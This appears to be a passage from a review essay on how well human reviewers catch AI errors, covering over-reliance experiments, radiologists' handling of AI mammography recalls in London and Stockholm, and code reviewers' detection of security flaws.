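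People followed 80 of every 100 wrong answers they asked for. In roughly 27 of those 80 cases they would otherwise have solved the puzzle, and in the other 53 they would have been wrong anyway. The experiment's design made such correlated errors likely, because the assistant gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach by themselves.

Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

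Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But how often people followed the assistant can't show how much they scrutinised its answers. The other two experiments give better evidence on this because they changed how much people could think or wanted to think.

In one of these experiments, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, 32.6% of them were right, compared with 46.9% of people who had no time limit. People without the limit followed 80.3% of the assistant's correct answers and 74.6% of its wrong ones, so their ability to tell the two apart was weak. People with the limit followed 67.4% of the correct answers and 72.3% of the wrong ones, which shows no such ability, though the drop was not statistically significant.

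In the remaining experiment, with 450 people, some participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a 20-dollar lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither pay nor feedback. They also rejected fewer of its correct answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, was about 1.2 with pay and feedback and about 0.3 with neither.

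Seeing an AI tool make errors may instead make people distrust it generally. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The more errors people saw, the less they later offered to pay to use the tool, with the average offer falling from 27 cents to 21. But errors on simple diagrams did not lower offers significantly more than errors on complicated ones. People treated the errors as evidence about the tool's overall quality. Such distrust would have made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more correct answers too.

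A better explanation is that pay and feedback made people work the puzzles out. On the one puzzle that each person attempted without the assistant, accuracy was 64.2% with pay and feedback and 42.4% without. People got better at both solving puzzles and rejecting wrong answers, as one would expect if they caught errors by finding the answer themselves. Pay and feedback did not fully protect them, because the paid group solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the assistant was set to be wrong, about 19 points fewer than they solved alone.

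These results suggest that missing knowledge doesn't explain every case in which people accept wrong advice. Many people could have solved the puzzle but didn't try until someone paid them and marked their answers. But effort helped because the puzzles contained all the information needed to solve them. It would help much less when a reviewer lacks a necessary fact.

### Giving up "I don't know"

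*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions that most people can't answer, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer.

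The researchers picked details that people rarely describe online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on every question except the hardest. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, but provide little evidence of how often they would receive it.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the test with wrong answers written in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also measured confidence. Access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

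Financial incentives helped only a little. Participants in some groups gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With a reminder of these stakes before every question, people who could ask the AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, while people without AI declined 41% of the time instead of 32%. Those with access asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still below the 27% that people achieved with the same stakes and no AI.

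In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, as AI summaries do in search engines. When no money was at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% among people who saw no advice. With money at stake, the figures were 7% and 39%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had little way of knowing that. Someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia had a reason to follow this one, and trusting it might have worked well on ordinary questions. The experiments do establish that people shown an answer rarely reported that they could not judge it. An organisation that relies on reviewers to pass doubtful cases to someone better informed would hear about very few of them.

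### Experience and the ability to answer unaided

The best-known evidence on whether expertise protects people from wrong AI advice is an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, before most doctors had used a language model. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

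| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, though even they were wrong more often than right. This gap between the groups is what one would expect if reviewers use their own knowledge to detect errors.

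The gradient could also arise because experienced radiologists are more confident and follow less advice of any kind. Separating knowledge from confidence requires knowing how each radiologist would have rated the same image without a suggestion. Sánchez adds that a system wrong on 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings, so the percentages are weak evidence of the effect's size in ordinary screening.

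In the Swedish study *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 doctors and medical students looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums. They had 30 seconds to decide whether each ear was normal, had an acute infection or had fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnoses from an invented AI system that was right on 18 and wrong on 3. The table gives the share of final answers that were right, split by whether the participant's first answer was right.

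| | Person's first answer was right | Person's first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice was wrong | 148 of 322 (46%) | 44 of 455 (10%) |
| AI advice was right | 2,848 of 3,132 (91%) | 784 of 1,530 (51%) |

People seldom overcame wrong advice unless they had already known the answer. Of the 192 correct final answers given against wrong advice, 148 came from participants who had been right the first time. The other 44 corrected a wrong first answer, but these corrections may have been partly due to chance, since people weren't perfectly consistent between rounds and abandoned a correct answer 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with it.

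Participants gave up a correct diagnosis in 54% of the cases where the AI contradicted it. They switched about as often when the AI was right, adopting its diagnosis in 51% of the cases where their own had been wrong. In 1,852 cases, either the participant's first diagnosis or the AI's was right, but not both. Participants ended up right in 932 of these, or 50%, while taking the AI's diagnosis every time would have made them right in 83%. The advice still raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, because it was usually correct.

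The results by experience help to explain the gradient among the radiologists. These figures are for the three photographs with wrong advice.

| Clinical experience | Right without advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors did best against wrong advice mainly because they had started with more correct answers. Their share of correct answers fell from 56% to 36%, a drop as large as any other group's, so it is hard to agree with Hedman and colleagues that incorrect suggestions did not mislead them. Experience did help somewhat, since students lost about half of their correct answers, while doctors with more than five years of practice lost about a third.

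These figures come from only three photographs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The three were also harder than the other 18, with 41% of first answers correct compared with 67%, so people got the wrong advice on photographs they were already unsure about. That makes the test severe, though not unrealistic, since real AI systems may also fail on the images that doctors find hardest.

### Reviewers who noticed that something was wrong

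Reviewers in some experiments are more discerning. In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 educational videos on ten aspects, from factual accuracy to pacing. The experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points out of five. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

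The experts' average agreement was 2.73 with the planted errors and 3.85 with correct scores. Dong and colleagues summarise this difference as an AUC of 0.77, which means that experts agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen correct AI score about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

That is clear evidence that the experts could tell correct scores from wrong ones, but ranking two outputs is easier than deciding to object to one. If agreement of 2 or lower counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and falsely flagged 10% of the correct scores. They gave many of the errors middling agreement instead of objecting. They also rarely acted on their doubts, changing their own earlier scores in 21% of ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% where it was correct.

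The experts noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of those that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. All of them had scored the videos before seeing the AI's score, so a larger error usually meant a larger conflict with their own score. In this task, the planted scores that differed most from a reviewer's own were also the most clearly wrong, so comparing the two was a useful check. The same check would make reviewers more likely to reject a correct output that differed just as much from their own judgment.

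Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, also found that clinicians often accepted AI advice despite trusting it less. They gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short medical cases with AI recommendations, 11 of them wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They rejected 16% of the correct ones. The researchers told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, so they made these errors despite seeing the system fail repeatedly.

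In an exploratory analysis, the difference in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was 0.7 points larger among people with more than ten years of experience and about 0.3 points smaller on cases that participants found hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

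The rates from these experiments allow a rough comparison. In the table, sensitivity (d′) is calculated from each group's combined rates. For the teaching videos, "rejected" means low stated agreement.

| Task and conditions | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no pay or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Puzzles, in the laboratory | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
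| Medical cases, mostly nurses, with feedback | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Teaching videos, experts who had scored them first | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Puzzles, with pay and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

The tasks are too different for the exact order to mean much. All the groups could tell wrong outputs from correct ones to some degree, but none rejected more than half of the errors. The three groups with the highest sensitivity had either received regular feedback or formed their own view before they saw the AI's.

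Some people tend to rely on their own judgement over AI advice. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, summarised by Choudhury and colleagues, 223 dermatologists followed correct AI advice more than wrong advice, but mostly relied on themselves. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that their own results may differ because they studied nurses judging short written cases, not specialists classifying skin images. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets also leaned towards relying on themselves.

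How readily people accept an AI's advice seems to depend on whether they already have an answer they believe in, so the trials with doctors and puzzle-solvers don't show that people generally accept whatever an AI tells them. Specialists who trust their own reading are harder to mislead, but they can dismiss correct findings that they did not make themselves, as some breast-screening readers do.

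### The errors researchers can plant

To plant an error, researchers must know the correct answer. They usually also want participants to have a fair chance of finding it, since otherwise the experiment would measure ignorance instead of over-reliance. The registration of the Qazi trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies subtle but clinically significant errors that "should be identifiable by trained doctors". Choudhury and colleagues checked their cases against a medical textbook and had a physician approve them. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors because the experts had reached no clear consensus or because finding them required knowledge from outside the video.

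These are sensible choices for testing whether people use the knowledge they have. But the hit rates only cover errors that a competent reviewer could catch, and the rate for harder errors is probably lower. The experiments are also unrepresentative in other ways, which could push the hit rates up or down. The AI was wrong in anything from a seventh of cases to nearly all of them, so attentive participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a system that seldom fails. But no patient or customer could be harmed, so people may have tried less hard than they would at work.

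The film questions come closest to testing people on something they can't judge, because the researchers knew the answers and most participants did not. On these questions, people with access to AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. A similar experiment could give generalists a specialist's problem. This would simulate an expert reviewing work outside their own field, but not a case where no human expert can assess the output.

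One of the teaching videos, about meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm), contained a genuine mistake. It placed the copying of DNA in a stage called prophase I, but cells copy their DNA before the division begins. The AI judge caught the mistake, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in their first round of scoring. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

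The researchers' screening rule would have excluded a planted error of this kind, because finding it takes knowledge of biology that the video doesn't supply. They could recognise the AI's objection as correct only because biologists already know when cells copy their DNA. If nobody can yet confirm or refute an AI's claim, researchers can't label it right or wrong in advance, so they can't use it as a planted error.

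## Mammography: what reviewers do when AI reports a cancer they did not see

In breast screening, researchers can wait to find out whether radiologists were right to dismiss an AI system's mark on a mammogram. If the woman turns out to have a tumour two years later, researchers can go back to the old image and count the dismissal as a wrong rejection.

### How later diagnoses supply the answer

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. In double reading, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want to recall the woman.

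Researchers classify cancers by when they are found. A screen-detected cancer is found through screening. An interval cancer is found after a normal result and before the next invitation, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. A next-round cancer is found at the following screening visit.

Warren and colleagues' follow-up covered the full gap between screening visits. They counted 723 cancers: 352 screen-detected, 136 interval and 235 next-round. In the 371 interval and next-round cases, the original screening had ended without a diagnosis. If an AI system flagged one of these women, it reported a cancer that the people responsible for her screening had not found.

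### What arbitration did with the AI's recalls

Warren and colleagues started with 50,000 women from two London screening centres and could use the records of 45,602. They compared two versions of double reading. The human arm used the two original readers' decisions on each mammogram. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google software.

Twenty-two accredited readers, with an average of 13.5 years of experience, then worked in pairs through the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration in either arm. They looked at each woman's current and earlier images before seeing the AI's marks and the first reader's notes, so they could form their own view first.

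In the table, "flagged" means at least one of the two initial readers, human or AI, wanted a recall. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Cancers | Arm | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected (352) | AI | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) | 93% |
| Screen-detected (352) | Human | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 93% |
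| Interval (136) | AI | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) | 27% |
| Interval (136) | Human | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 38% |
| Next-round (235) | AI | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) | 24% |
| Next-round (235) | Human | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 43% |

Using AI more than doubled the number of interval and next-round cancers that reached arbitration, from 51 to 124. But the pairs recalled only 31 of the women with these cancers in the AI arm, compared with 21 in the human arm, so the AI arm's lead shrank from 73 cancers to 10. Across all cancers, sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, a difference that could be due to chance.

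The human arm also lost most of its hard cases, so a dislike of machines can't be the whole explanation. The pairs kept 41% of the interval and next-round cancers in the human arm and 25% in the AI arm. That gap is hard to interpret because the numbers are small and both arms share a first reader. The human arm's hard cases were also an unusual selection, because if a reader flagged one of these women at her original screening, someone must later have cleared her, either at arbitration or after further tests.

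A more telling comparison uses only the AI's recalls. The software recalled about 105 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers, and the pairs overruled it on 80 of them, or 76%. It also recalled 3,124 women who had no cancer, and the pairs overruled it on 2,307 of those, or 74%. The pairs therefore rejected the AI's recall about as often when screening had missed a cancer as when the woman had none. If rejecting a wrong recall counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, the hit rate was 74% and the false-alarm rate 76%, which puts sensitivity (d′) at roughly zero.

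The pairs overruled the software far less often on screen-detected cancers. It recalled about 332 women with these cancers, and the pairs overruled it on 13, or 4%, which gives a d′ of about 2.4. This figure overstates how well arbitration works, because a human reader had often flagged the same woman, and one of the centres doesn't arbitrate when both readers agree. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if reviewers can confirm an AI's finding only when they can see it themselves.

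### What was in the overruled recalls

Altogether, the pairs overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. Counting all 93 as correct AI findings favors the software, because it may have marked the wrong place in some cases. For 84 of the women, experts outside the reading study had marked where the cancer was or later appeared, and their records show how often the AI had marked the right place.

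| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, along with other areas | 20 |
| One of several cancers, but not all | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

In the 36 cases where every mark was in the wrong place, the software had still correctly flagged the woman. A pair of reviewers who dismissed such a mark as harmless tissue had judged it correctly. Some of these flags were probably coincidences. The software flagged 7% of women without cancer, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 interval and next-round cases by chance.

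Other software has the same weakness. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with earlier breast surgery or with clips left by a biopsy. The AI gave an intermediate or elevated risk score to 10 of 18 mammograms that preceded an interval cancer, but marked the cancer itself in only 3.

Even where the AI had found the right spot, it often gave readers little help. It drew boxes without showing a confidence level for any of them. Overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 misplaced boxes, compared with 0.52 for cancer cases in general. Readers said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the overruled cancer cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm.

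The readers could also consult images from earlier screening rounds, which the software did not analyse. Such images were available for about 75% of the overruled cancer cases, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually less worrying than a new one. Comparing images over time is good practice, but it may have led the readers to dismiss slow-growing cancers.

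Arbitration also raised specificity, the share of healthy women who are not recalled, from 88.2% to 96.8% in the AI arm. For every cancer on which the pairs overruled the AI, they spared about 25 healthy women a recall (2,307 ÷ 93). If only the 48 women with at least one correctly marked cancer count as losses, the figure is about 48. Arbitration was worthwhile if finding one of these cancers earlier matters less than avoiding 25 to 48 unnecessary recalls. That depends partly on how fast the cancers grow, and some would never have caused trouble in the woman's lifetime.

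### Stockholm: recalls and cancers by who raised the alarm

In ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial that found the 55-year-old woman's tumour, the radiologists' decisions affected real patients, unlike those in London. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reported the trial's main results for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman, and they could see the AI's score and the outline of any suspicious area.

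Adding the AI to the two radiologists raised the number of cancers found from 250 to 269. The 19 extra cancers were in women whom only the AI had flagged, and in all 19 the AI had marked the right place. Eleven were invasive, and five were larger than 2 centimetres or had reached a lymph node. The AI failed to flag 23 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged. Lunit helped fund the trial and reimbursed the hospital's costs.

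*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, examined how the consensus discussion had treated each kind of flag. The counts below are from that paper and cover 54,991 women. The last column, calculated from those counts, is the number of cancers found divided by the total number of flags, not just the number of recalls.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer among recalled women | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
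|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 4.8 |
| AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10.1 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14.3 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 96.5 |
| AI and two radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 283.1 |

The radiologists recalled women a third as often after a flag from the AI alone as after a flag from a single colleague. Even so, they found about 10 cancers per 1,000 AI-only flags and about 5 per 1,000 single-radiologist flags. Those rates are based on only 19 and 9 cancers, so some of the difference could be chance. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar pattern for invasive cancers, which were found in 13% of the women recalled after an AI-only flag and 3% of those recalled after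 a single radiologist's. The difference therefore doesn't come only from early growths that might never have spread.

Of the women whom radiologists recalled because of the AI's flag alone, 22% had cancer. That rate is a poor guide to how many of the 1,800 women they dismissed had cancer, because the radiologists recalled the women who looked most suspicious. If 22% of the dismissed women had also had cancer, there would have been about 400 more cases, which is more than the whole trial found.

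An unbiased panel could produce the same figures. Suppose the panel recalls every woman whose risk it puts above 2%, whoever flagged her. Suppose also that the AI flags a few alarming spots and many harmless ones, while radiologists mostly flag vague shadows that each carry a risk of 3% or 4%. The panel will then recall a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI than of those flagged by radiologists, but it will find cancer in a larger share of the AI-flagged women it recalls.

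To detect a double standard, researchers need to know how many of the dismissed women had cancer. The panel recalled women flagged by two radiologists even though only 2.5% of them proved to have it. If the panel judged risk accurately and held the AI's flags to the same standard, it would dismiss only women whose risk was below 2.5%, so at most about 45 of the 1,800 women dismissed after an AI-only flag would have cancer. More than that would suggest a stricter standard for the AI, but fewer would not rule one out, since the panel may have been willing to recall women at even lower risk.

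The trial team planned to count interval cancers after 23 months. AuntMinnie reported in March 2025 that this analysis was still to come, and the team had apparently not published it by early December 2026. Longer follow-up can considerably change how AI recalls are judged. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes van Winkel and colleagues, who studied cancers that AI detected and radiologists missed, as warning that apparent false positives may later prove clinically relevant.

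Other studies allow a rough estimate of what the Stockholm follow-up might find. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the interval-cancer results of MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial that compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading. The group screened without AI had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer*. At that rate, about 97 of the Stockholm women would have developed an interval cancer.

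The Google software in London flagged 27% of interval cancers. The system in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, which analysed 306,839 British mammograms, flagged 41%. If the Stockholm software did about as well, it flagged between 26 and 40 women who went on to have an interval cancer. That would be more than the 19 cancers the trial found through AI-only flags, but fewer than the 45 that a consistent panel might have let through. Radiologists would also have flagged some of the 26 to 40 women. The estimate uses rates from other software and screening programmes, so it can't replace the follow-up.

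### Readers ignored computer marks before modern AI

Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, tested computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas, on 300 film mammograms. The original readers had missed a cancer in 66 of them, and the other 234 came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Eight radiologists assessed every case with and without the computer's marks. On average they ignored 71% of the marks that correctly showed a cancer.

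Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD* describes an early presentation of the experiment in 2006. The software placed about 600 false marks, two per case, and the radiologists rightly ignored most of them. The software helped them raise their sensitivity from 58% to 64%, but they would have recalled 85 of the 234 healthy women instead of 76.

A screening mammogram shows each breast from two angles. When a cancer was visible from both angles, the radiologists were twice as likely to reject the software's mark if it appeared in only one view as when it appeared in both. Cancers marked in both views tended to be easier to see, so, as in London, readers accepted the software's marks more readily when the cancer was conspicuous.

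Nishikawa's 71% is close to the 76% of interval and next-round cancers on which the London pairs overruled the AI, although the two experiments measured different things. False marks became much rarer between the two experiments, falling to 0.12 per case for the Google software. If readers had ignored the computer only because it made so many false marks, one would expect them to have accepted many more of its correct marks by 2026.

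### Distrust, invisible signs and sensible caution

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the Stockholm radiologists relied less on the AI than on one another. The best evidence is how often the panel recalled women with two flags. It recalled 57% of women flagged by two radiologists but not the AI, and only 39% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, although these flags led to the detection of nearly seven times as many cancers per 1,000.

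Selective recall can't easily explain that difference. For the flags from two radiologists to match the other group's cancer rate, the panel would have had to miss about 52 cancers among the 269 women it sent home. That is implausible, because it found only 9 among the 360 women it considered more suspicious. In both groups a radiologist had also seen something suspicious, so the panel was not judging a sign that only the AI had noticed. The radiologists seem to have given too much weight to a colleague's agreement and too little to the AI's.

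The panel may have done this without any hostility to machines, because nobody had the totals during the trial that would show agreement between the AI and one radiologist was such a strong sign of cancer. Inexperience may have had a similar effect in London, where only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. At the end of that study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Radiologists can also trust software too much, as they did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

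When only the AI flagged an image, the Stockholm panel knew that two radiologists had examined it and found nothing, whereas a flag from a single radiologist meant that only one other radiologist, along with the AI, had found nothing. In the 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing about the two negative readings made the panel more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. The panel might have been just as sceptical of a third radiologist who flagged something two others had passed over. To isolate distrust of AI, researchers would have to attribute the same marks to a colleague in some cases and to the software in others, which neither trial did.

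Radiologists do make use of AI in some arrangements. In MASAI, where AI supported their reading, screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, at the same specificity of 98.5%. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The hardest cases may contain nothing that a radiologist can recognise. Several teams have shown radiologists the last normal mammogram of women who later developed an interval cancer, and asked whether there had been anything to see. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that there was nothing to see in 69% of 119 Swiss cases. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* puts the figure at 41% of 46 cases screened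 with a layered form of mammography. The British cohort in *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* had the lowest share of cancers that readers could have caught, with 13% classed as missed.

These reviewers had hindsight. A reader at the original screening would have found even less, and pointing to the right spot may not have helped. This fits the 24 London cases in which the AI marked only the cancer and the pair still dismissed it. But some signs do persuade people once software has pointed them out, since the Stockholm panel recalled 19 women with cancers that two radiologists had passed over. AuntMinnie reports that the Stockholm researchers said signs marked only by the AI may be less obvious to radiologists, and did not treat the low recall rate as proof of mistrust.

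Caution about the AI's marks is also reasonable. In London the software recalled about 30 healthy women for every woman with an interval or next-round cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined what such false alarms look like by running two AI models, one of them a later version of the Stockholm software, on about 130,000 Norwegian mammograms. Slightly under 90% of the mammograms that scored in the highest 5% did not show cancer.

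They then took 120 high-scoring mammograms from women who remained free of cancer for up to six years. In about 70% of them, the AI had marked only calcifications, small calcium deposits that are common in healthy breasts. None showed a spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from it, although this was the most frequent feature in a comparison group of 120 cancers. Two radiologists rated 93% of the false alarms as plainly negative when they had earlier images to compare, and 58% when they did not.

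The radiologists knew that these women had no cancer, which must have made it easier to call the marks harmless. A reader who learned from this to ignore calcifications would risk missing the 25% of cancers in which they were the only visible sign. Experience with false alarms can teach people which marks to doubt, but some of those marks will be correct.

Readers also flag fewer mammograms when cancer is rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists in routine screening flagged 34% of a set of mammograms, while radiologists in a study where half of the women had cancer flagged 59% of the same set.

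Caution explains why readers dismiss so many of the AI's recalls, but not why readers in London dismissed correct recalls as often as false ones. The signs of cancer must have been very hard to judge, or the AI's marks too poorly placed to help. Signs that readers could not see and sensible caution together account for most of the London result. In Stockholm, radiologists tended to give more weight to a colleague than to the AI, which probably also contributed.

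Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If readers are too suspicious of AI, records of how often its marks prove right could help. If they can't tell its correct marks from its false ones, they need evidence beyond the mammogram it marked.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can supply such evidence. It finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers used AI to pick out women at high risk of cancer after a normal mammogram. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among those who then had an MRI scan. The scan could reveal a tumour even if a radiologist could not see what the AI had responded to on the mammogram.

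## Whether reviewers find only the errors they expect

The radiologists in the screening studies knew what to look for, because they only had to decide whether an image showed cancer. A computer program or a scientific paper can be wrong in dozens of ways. Reviewers can't check for all of them, so they have to choose what to look for, often without realizing it.

The claim that reviewers catch only the errors they already suspect could mean several things. Reviewers may look for familiar kinds of error and overlook the rest. A cue, such as a warning or a colleague's comment, may narrow their search, so that they find more of the errors it mentions and fewer of the others. Or it may widen the search by reminding them of errors they would not have considered. A cue could also do both, by adding one kind of error to the search and drawing attention away from others.

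### Security flaws with and without a warning

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested how much a flaw's familiarity affects whether reviewers find it. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. In every case the program accepted information from users without checking it.

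For 80 of the reviewers, the flaw allowed SQL injection, a standard textbook attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. For the other 66, the program accepted a negative number that would unfairly benefit the user. Both flaws have similar remedies, and reviewers could spot either from the code alone, but the negative number isn't associated with a well-known attack.

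Reviewers got no hint that the study was about security. In the group whose code contained a SQL injection, 65% found it, while 21% of the group whose code contained an unchecked number found that flaw. The two groups did about equally well on an ordinary bug that both versions contained (49% and 56%), so the gap probably doesn't reflect a difference in effort or general skill.

The researchers then told everyone that the code had a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let people who had missed it look again. On the second look, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did.

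Some of these people might have succeeded on a second look even without the warning. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by assigning reviewers to groups with different instructions and having each person review the code once. The code contained two flaws: it wrote users' passwords, unencrypted, to a log file when an error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. Thirty-three reviewers received no special instructions, while 41 others were told that the researchers were interested in security.

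The table combines the two experiments. In the first two rows, the same people looked twice. In the last two rows, "found only with a prompt" is the difference between the two groups.

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found only with a prompt | Missed even with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Unchecked number | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Passwords in the log file | 3% | 43% | 54% |
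| Outdated password protection | 21% | 40% | 39% |

When Braz and colleagues prompted reviewers with one instruction, the share who found a flaw rose from 3% to 46% in one comparison and from 21% to 61% in another. These are large effects for a single instruction. The researchers describe prompted reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain.

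For three of the four flaws, about half of the reviewers who had missed the flaw found it after the prompt. They could recognise the flaw but had not been looking for it. Several said they had concentrated on the code's structure or readability, and one had assumed that somebody else would assess its security.

The prompt reduced misses of the unchecked number by only 13%. Telling reviewers to look for a security flaw helps little if they don't know what this one would look like. In eight explanations, people who missed it said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the security flaw and stopped looking.

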